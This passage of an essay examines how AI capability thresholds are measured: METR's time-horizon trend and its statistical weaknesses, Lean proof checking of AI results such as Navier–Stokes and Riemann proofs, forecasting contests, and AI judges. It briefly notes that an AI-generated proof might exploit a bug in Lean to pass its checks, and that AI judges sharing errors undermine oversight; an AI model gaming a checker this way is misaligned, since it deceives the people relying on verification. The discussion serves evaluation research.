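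The record makes a horizon of 17 hours unlikely, which gives a lower bound. It gives no upper bound, because the longer the horizon, the better it fits the data, so the estimate is infinite. The Epoch index has the same weakness, since a score of 100% would place a model infinitely far above the benchmark.

Opus 4.6 did fail some tasks, so METR could calculate a horizon. To find the interval, METR thousands of times draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. Some draws leave out most of the tasks that the model failed, which produces very long horizons. The top of the interval therefore reflects a shortage of hard tasks more than evidence that the model can do 66 hours of work. The first interval for Opus 4.5 had reached past 20 hours, and METR attributed that upper limit to noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's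 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Only longer or harder tasks can fix this, and METR's staff doubted that they could write them fast enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that models' time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

METR published new tasks on November 20, 2026, and Newsroom America reports that some would take people far longer than any in the original set. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They reported the tasks that need research judgment separately. An increase from one hour to 27 is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the roughly 20 months between the two publications. That is slightly slower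 than 3.6 months per doubling, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the difference may mean nothing.

The faster trend moves forecasts much earlier. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, models would get there around September 2027. Such dates depend on the shape of the trend as well as its speed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible trends to the version 1.1 data. All four fit equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

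### Timing work that few people finish

Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, they hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. They took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours.

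People often fail these tasks too. On the largest group of longer tasks, only 286 of about 460 attempts gave a usable success. For 21 tasks where nobody succeeded, the researchers estimated the time from informal trial runs and from similar tasks that people had finished. For seven hard research problems, they instead fixed the human time at eight hours and required a model to match the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours.

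Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid measurement of human working time for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks matter most for new models, but METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A 12-hour horizon therefore depends mostly on experts' estimates.

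More measurements would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours, more human time than the entire original study, and easily cost more than a million dollars. This estimate assumes that all the attempts succeed. If people succeeded as often as they did on the earlier long tasks, two successes per task would take about 160 attempts, or over 5,000 hours. People probably fail 32-hour tasks more often than they failed those earlier ones.

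### How errors in human time affect a date

METR treats each human time as exact when it fits the curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) dropped that assumption and allowed for tasks with few human attempts, tasks that nobody completed, and failed attempts. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons were much less certain, because if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

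An error of this kind leaves the doubling time alone because it multiplies every horizon by the same number. If people really need twice as long as METR recorded, a rise from 1 hour to 8 becomes a rise from 2 hours to 16, which is still three doublings. The effect on the date of a threshold is:

shift in months = doubling time in months × log₂(error factor)

An error in human time by a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings. This moves the date by 4.3 months in either direction if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by 8.4 months if it is seven months, as in the first study. The same error therefore moves the date less when models improve faster.

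Some of the error makes horizons too short, because METR's average leaves out failed human attempts. A person who gives up on a task after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish it. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make the crossings about 1.3 to 2 months earlier at the current pace.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also change the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner. In that case, METR has underestimated both the length of its long tasks and the horizons of recent models, and the true trend is faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

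The curve is another source of error because it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relation from data on 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold of 10 minutes would be a poor choice, since a small gain in capability could move a model from well below the threshold to well above it.

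A two-parameter curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for doing better. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed cuts its horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR has also made mistakes in the fitting. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes correcting one that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut them by up to 20%, or about a month's progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

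### Unrealistic tasks and the 50% standard

METR's graph is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, but its critics doubt that it measures anything of practical importance. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed only a few people, largely from its researchers' own circles. He can support the first objection with METR's own description of the tasks. A program must be able to score each task, which leaves little room for value judgments. None of the tasks involves working with or against others, few require care with a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake.

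To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had given their longer tasks a point for each of 16 features of messy real work, such as novelty or a changing environment. Each added point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, so Witkin is right that the horizons would be shorter on more realistic tasks. But between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier tasks. That supports the trend, at least for mildly messy tasks. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

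The criticism of the sample is a stronger objection to the horizons than to the trend. If METR's acquaintances are unusually quick, all the human times are too short, and the earlier calculation applies. The trend would be distorted only if they were especially quick at the long tasks.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes the choice of a 50% success threshold. He wrote in May 2026, when METR had put Claude Mythos at 16 hours and commentators worried that METR had run out of tasks. He argues that 50% is a low standard for a technology whose main problem is reliability, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if the threshold is 80% or 95%. He adds that the graph covers only software.

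Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. In METR's first estimate, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models' 80% horizons. Across the whole series, however, Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times of 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50%. Requiring a higher success rate therefore delays the date when models reach a threshold, but up to 2025 it had not changed how fast horizons grew.

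That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same curve produces both figures. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, since this flattens the curve. Defective tasks also limit the success rate any model can reach, as wrong answer keys do on a question set.

The reliability a user needs depends on the consequences of failure. If software can recognise a correct result, a user can run the model several times and keep a result that works. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would give at least one success 97% of the time. But a 50% success rate may also mean that the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts don't help.

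People aren't fully reliable on these tasks either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length of the longest tasks on which a model still succeeds more often than METR's human testers. By that standard, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This may make the models look better than they are, because the testers were offered bonuses for speed and may have given up on tasks they could have finished. Still, a fixed standard doesn't always favour the model, since 50% is above the human success rate on tasks that most people fail.

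### Benchmark hours and working hours

Models' performance on work that somebody needed done is a better test of realism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for AI agents on tasks inside the company, grouped by how long a person would need. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, assuming that tasks in the two groups would take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

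| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such data discredit the graphs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

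The gap is smaller at 50%. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied for October, and most of that difference could come from whose working time each organization measures. METR's horizons use the time of skilled outsiders, while OpenAI's figures may refer to its own researchers, who know the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some tasks from METR's own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, 27 hours for an outsider corresponds to 1.5 to 5.4 hours for an insider, a range that includes OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

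This explanation doesn't account for a gap of 33 or 41 times at 80%. Part of that gap may come from how the benchmark horizons were estimated. Naam's comparison converted the models' scores on a capabilities index into horizons, using a rule of thumb that about five points equal one doubling, instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. The rest probably arises because some requests in real work are badly specified or depend on things nobody wrote down, and a model can fail these however short they are. Such failures reduce success on short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon in particular.

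In the table, the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. That is a doubling time of about five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, which agrees with Naam, but I got my 80% figures by extending a curve fitted to only two points from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. The mix of work can also change from month to month. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so a shift from the first kind to the second would lower the average even if the model stayed the same. Researchers are also likely to give agents harder work as the agents improve.

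Whether models have reached the threshold of a day's work without help depends on which tasks are used to measure them. On METR's tasks, the length of task that models complete half the time passed eight hours in early 2026, by the central estimates. On OpenAI's own tasks, it was still below eight hours in October, when agents completed 35% of the tasks that take four to eight hours. If the workplace horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach eight hours in the summer of 2027.

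### An order without a unit of distance

Lewis makes a more general objection, which would hold even if every task were realistic and every measurement of human working time were exact. He argues that scores show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at it, but nobody would say 50% better. Claims about how fast AI is improving need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature.

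The Epoch index appears to be such a scale, but its distances come from the choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark counts for nearly five times as much as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two steps count the same. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues tried both and found that they fit the scores about equally well. On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also about twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the opposite of most people's impression. Lewis argues that the data can't show whether the index or that impression is right.

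Hours have a true zero and a real unit, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. If it were, the step from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes in his figures, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is only 1.3 doublings. He also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points on METR's tasks, so the well-known exponential growth in horizons corresponds to nearly linear growth in test scores. He attributes this to human working time growing exponentially as tasks get harder.

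Dating when models cross a threshold usually requires only a pass mark and an ordering of the models, not a unit of distance. Any relabelling of the scale that preserves this order also preserves the date. Lewis's argument does not undermine the claim that models can complete software tasks of a certain length with a 50% success rate, or the 3.6-month doubling time, as long as the doubling is stated in hours.

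Claims that AI progress has accelerated are more open to doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Lewis suggests that the tests may account for the 2024 speed-up in both the index and the time horizons. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared that year, just as developers began to release reasoning models, and these benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones do. METR's longer tasks likewise seem to separate models more sharply than its one-step tasks, so steady progress would look faster once models reached the longer tasks. He admits his evidence is far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would have produced much the same data.

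The objection matters most when the threshold is a rate of progress. Naam reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found the company's internal capability index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. An index that ranked the same models in the same order but spaced them differently could give a higher or lower figure, and a company that had promised to act when the rate of progress doubled would then act on a different date.

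## Results that can be checked without a human grader

Test programs, the rules of a game and proof-checking software can establish some successes without a grader's opinion or a place on a statistical scale. A forecast about a dated event can be checked once the date has passed.

### Hard to find, easy to check

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. One of the unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is to find one with 668 rows. The grid's 446,224 cells can be filled in 2^446,224 ways, which is too many to try. A computer can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 150 million multiplications and perhaps a second.

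The check is this easy only if a valid grid exists. If none exists, a solver has no grid to submit and must prove that every possible filling fails. Mathematicians also do not know for certain that finding answers is harder than checking them in general. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes this question, P versus NP, as one of the major outstanding problems in computational mathematics.

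Programmers check code by running it. Huyen gives an example from HumanEval, in which a model must write a function that decides whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The function must pass seven test cases. But a function that never compares the first number with the last, and is otherwise correct, also passes all seven. Given the list 1.0, 5.0, 9.0, 1.1 and a distance of 0.3, it would miss that 1.0 and 1.1 are close enough. Passing tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass tests.

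HumanEval can count a problem as solved if any of several attempts passes, so two models' scores are comparable only if both models had the same number of attempts.

Chess players turn the results of their games into ratings with a formula in which d is the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%. The scale has no maximum, unlike an exam. But if a program wins every game, the results give only a lower bound on its rating until it plays a stronger opponent, which may have to be a later version of the same program.

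### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof that a person or model has written as code. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean has a large outer layer, which translates the author's shortcuts into a minimal language, and a small kernel, which checks the translated proof. The article compares the kernel to an auditor who can confirm that the accounts balance without knowing the business.

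Human referees can struggle with long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was 99% certain it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, and this work took from 2003 to 2014.

AI has made this kind of checking much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for a 166-page proof that OpenAI formalised in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and OpenAI may have run many agents at once, so the saving in labour is uncertain, but the saving in calendar time is clear. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro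 nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and AI formalised it in 11 days.

A Lean proof that compiles without errors may still be worthless. The author may have used Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or added an axiom that assumes the conclusion. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, because a model might exploit a bug in Lean. For these proofs, it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a file that states the theorem without proving it, and the model submits its solution separately. Comparator then checks that the two statements match, including all the definitions they rely on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently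 written proof-checking kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

None of these checks establish whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the claim that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square is true only because there are no such primes, but a proof assistant would accept a proof of it. A longer statement can be trivial because of how its terms are defined, which is harder to notice. The Lean community faced this problem after formalising a theorem of Peter Scholze, which states that certain quantities, written Ext, are all zero. If the team had defined Ext as zero, the proof would have been trivial and Lean would still have accepted it. A reader can rule that out only by examining the definitions.

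A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thinks a wrongly coded problem statement is a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean. People therefore mainly need to check the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, but they still need to know the subject well to do so.

### The fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the Euler equations are the version without viscosity. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and accepts a proof of any of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth flows never blow up, while under C and D some do, and a smooth outside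 force may act on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved statements C and D in 88 hours. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. The Lean code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* covers every positive viscosity. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community also ran the proof through checkers they had built, and it passed.

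Mathematicians then disagreed about whether the problem was solved. Scientific American reported that it was solved as written, but that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force. Lean could not settle this disagreement, because it was about which version of the problem mattered.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of blowup without a force. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they built an approximate solution numerically, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies close to it.

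| Blowup proved for | Outside force | Proved by | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Yes | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | September 7 |
| Euler | No | OpenAI's agents | September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | OpenAI's agents | September 8 |
| Euler | No | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with AI | November 20 |
| Navier–Stokes | No | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | November 20 |

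The date when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem is therefore September 8 by the official wording and November 20 by the stricter reading, even though both proofs are correct. The later date also depends on what counts as AI solving a problem. Lean checks a proof but doesn't record who had the ideas, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had heavy AI assistance. OpenAI's staff helped in a different way, by choosing the problem, assigning different statements to different groups of agents, and passing useful findings between the groups.

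Formal proofs make it easier to show when a result was proved. According to Computational Complexity, mathematicians now use Lean code as a timestamp, claiming a theorem before writing a readable account of it.

Alpöge took this furthest with his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he also released on November 20. He found it with Anthropic's Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Xataka reports how the proof fared on four questions that Buzzard had set eight days earlier for any proof "checked in Lean":

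- Is the statement correct? It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge had not written it himself.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does it prove that exact statement? Comparator confirmed that it does.
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Every kernel accepted it, and one needed only 28 minutes.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the kernels also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The correctness of the Riemann Hypothesis proof is better established than that of most published mathematics, even though nobody could have graded it by reading it.

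### Unsolved problems as tests

A test made of unsolved problems needs no answer key that a model could have memorised. Epoch AI writes programs that can recognise correct solutions to its open problems, although no solutions are known. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, one purpose of the set is to supply a "denominator", since impressive results alone don't show how many similarly interesting problems AI can solve. A comment on Understanding AI in August 2026 reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly the less interesting ones.

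Most announcements about AI and mathematics leave out the number of problems attempted. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. According to a guess in the Understanding AI comment, OpenAI succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. That would mean at least 200 to 1,000 attempts, which would have cost $40,000 to $200,000 or more if each failure cost as much as a success.

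Tao complains that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Even a disclosed failure can be hard to interpret. OpenAI says it tried every open Millennium problem in September but moved agents to Navier–Stokes once that looked promising, so the other problems never got a full trial.

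Each problem can also be used only once. After a solution is public, later models can look it up or learn it in training, so testers cannot use the same problem to compare a January model with a March one. Nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, either. It may be open because generations of experts failed to solve it or because few people tried. Epoch AI asks mathematicians to rate the importance of its problems, but those ratings don't measure difficulty.

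*First Proof*, by Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026), avoids some of these difficulties. Eleven mathematicians published ten questions that they had solved in their own research without releasing the solutions. They posted the solutions in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later. The solutions showed that the questions were solvable and made failures visible, but people had to read the submitted proofs. OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's ten answers were probably correct, then withdrew one of the six.

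For *UQ* (2025), Nie, Liu and colleagues at Stanford collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used AI validators to screen models' answers before people checked them. The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions. Wrong answers can pass, so this figure doesn't measure correctness. Some questions may also have gone unanswered because they were unclear or dull rather than hard.

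The broadest count covers problems that nobody selected for a test. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

An older estimate, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half were still open a century after they were posed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 of 100 problems in six months. The observed count is about 90 times higher. AI Impacts drew its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns of biases, but a different list could hardly explain a gap of that size.

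Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the common objection that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A fixed list also keeps the unsolved problems visible. But the count combines the work of many models and people, so it shows when mathematics changed better than it shows when any one system gained an ability.

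### Forecasts scored by events

A forecasting question has no answer when the forecaster replies, so neither contamination nor a mistaken expert can affect the key. Someone still has to word the question clearly and decide what happened, but the test is otherwise simple to mark. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, averaged over all questions:

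Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof made the outcome 1, so their score on that question is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no problem had been solved, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.01.

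One bad score doesn't make 10% an unreasonable forecast, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's error. That error is zero when p equals q, so honest forecasts score best on average.

Luck also makes good forecasters hard to tell apart. Suppose every event in a contest has a true chance of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% each time and a slightly worse one says 60%. Their expected scores differ by only 0.01, and that difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

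Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed, and on questions from May to August 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reports in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026). On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots gave it, and a 0.26-point lead means 1.003 times.

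AI teams therefore reached approximate parity with professional teams between spring 2025 and spring 2026. In September 2026 AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to an October AFP report. The comparison with professional teams is some of the best evidence of a threshold on work that requires judgment, because the professionals are a strong baseline and answered the same questions. It only covers events that resolve within months. A forecast about the effects of a law in 2050 can be checked the same way, but not until then.

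### Examinations written by an AI

People can only write a conventional test about things they know or can check. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes that the AI write the test instead. Experts must be unable to answer the questions with their usual tools, including other language models. The AI must have the answer key, and the answers must be easy to verify and understand afterwards. *Measuring ASI* concludes that an AI that can write such a test is obviously an artificial superintelligence (ASI), far smarter than people.

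These conditions are too easy to meet. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes and set the product as a factoring test. Experts can't find the factors, but anyone can check them, and the laptop already has the answer. It meets the conditions without being any more intelligent than before. A condition added later requires the AI to solve its own test without the key, which disqualifies the laptop. A large quantum computer running a factoring program would still pass, though few people would call it a superintelligence.

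The author tried the idea on two models in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an exam in which people had to find a 20-word sentence from its initials, its Scrabble value and the sum of its characters' numerical codes. The exam gave that sum as 14,048, but the sentence in the answer key adds up to 14,016, because the model used the code for a lowercase m instead of the opening capital M. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an exam that required finding the rule behind a list of words, then found that the first word broke the rule. A few minutes of arithmetic is enough to show that both exams failed.

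It is harder to show that experts cannot answer a question. They may have failed to answer one that an AI wrote yesterday only because they have spent one afternoon on it. Famous unsolved problems have decades of recorded failed attempts, so they make better questions than most that an AI could invent. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies the proposal to mathematics in this way and cites the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture as a result that is hard to find and easy to verify. The Riemann proof shows that a result can meet only half of the proposal's second condition, since people can verify its 17 million lines by machine without understanding them.

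The Canary Institute also converts the rarity of human achievements into an IQ. It estimates that one American in 8 million earns a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to an IQ of 177. AI systems earned a perfect score in July 2026. Even if the conversion made sense, the scale would end at about 195, the level of one person in 8 billion, because there are only about 8 billion people.

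The exam is best understood as a source of lower bounds on AI capability. If an AI repeatedly answers questions that experts have seriously tried and failed to answer, it is better than those experts at questions of that kind, but we would need separate evidence to show that it is better at anything else.

### Work that has no checker

All these checkers give strong lower bounds on capability, because a model cannot pass them by sounding convincing, but their upper bounds are weak. Xataka reports 650 failed attempts by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who had stopped counting there might have concluded that the problem was beyond it. An open problem on djbinder's list may be too hard for current models, or it may need a different prompt, more agents or another week.

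Automatic checks can confirm that a model broke into a simulated network, but they provide no evidence about work they can't mark, such as whether the model gave a client wise advice. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Huyen compares focusing on measurable applications to looking for a lost key under a lamp-post because the light is better there.

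The gap may also grow with training. A developer can use a checker to mark millions of practice attempts at almost no cost, so models probably improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Progress from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models are improving at essays, designs or medical advice. Testers need a judge to measure improvement on those tasks, and the cheapest one is another model.

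## AI judges and tests that need no answer key

To set up an AI judge, a tester gives a language model a question, one or two answers and an instruction to mark them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, compares two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two models' answers to the same question. This takes a lot of work when there are many models; 20 models, for example, make 190 pairs. In single grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. This is quicker, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when the tester changes the judge.

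The tester may also give the judge a reference answer. The judge then mostly compares responses with that answer, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Without a reference answer, the judge can rely only on its own knowledge.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reference answer matters to AI judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human experts marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict, which probably makes the AI judges look better than they would on ordinary work.

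Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. It received every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, its verdict counted as a tie. The table gives the agreement between GPT-4o and the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
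|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The drop in kappa on questions GPT-4o got wrong must come mostly from not having the right answer, rather than from those questions being harder to mark, because a human-written reference raises kappa to 0.83 on the same questions. GPT-4o was a worse judge when it used its own wrong answer as the reference than when it had no reference.

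Reference answers have to be correct, but a model can write them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and kappa averaged 0.61. It was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with no references and 0.21 with references that contained a deliberate mistake. Testers can therefore save work by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. The check is needed because models make mistakes, and when the researchers reviewed 40 of the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

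These judges are old, and a newer one can answer more questions. But the model under test is usually new too, and a capability threshold matters most on questions that earlier models could not answer. An older judge without a reference is least reliable on those questions. AI judges show the same weakness on professional examinations. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that an AI judge's marks on a Polish legal qualifying examination diverged substantially from the human examiners' marks.

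### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge's mistakes can favor weaker models that share them, whereas random mistakes would affect all models alike. If a judge wrongly believes the answer to a question is B, a weaker model with the same misconception answers B and gets the mark, while a stronger model correctly answers C and loses it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. The study compared 71 models from one leaderboard on four-option questions, counting only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more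 often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement arises because question writers include tempting wrong options, which would probably fool people too. Errors in the answer key also add to it, because two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing an error. But shared errors can distort marking whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for the others, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

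Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that choosing a judge from a different company is not enough to avoid favouritism. Like kappa, their measure of similarity between two models corrects for how often the models would agree by chance, given their accuracy.

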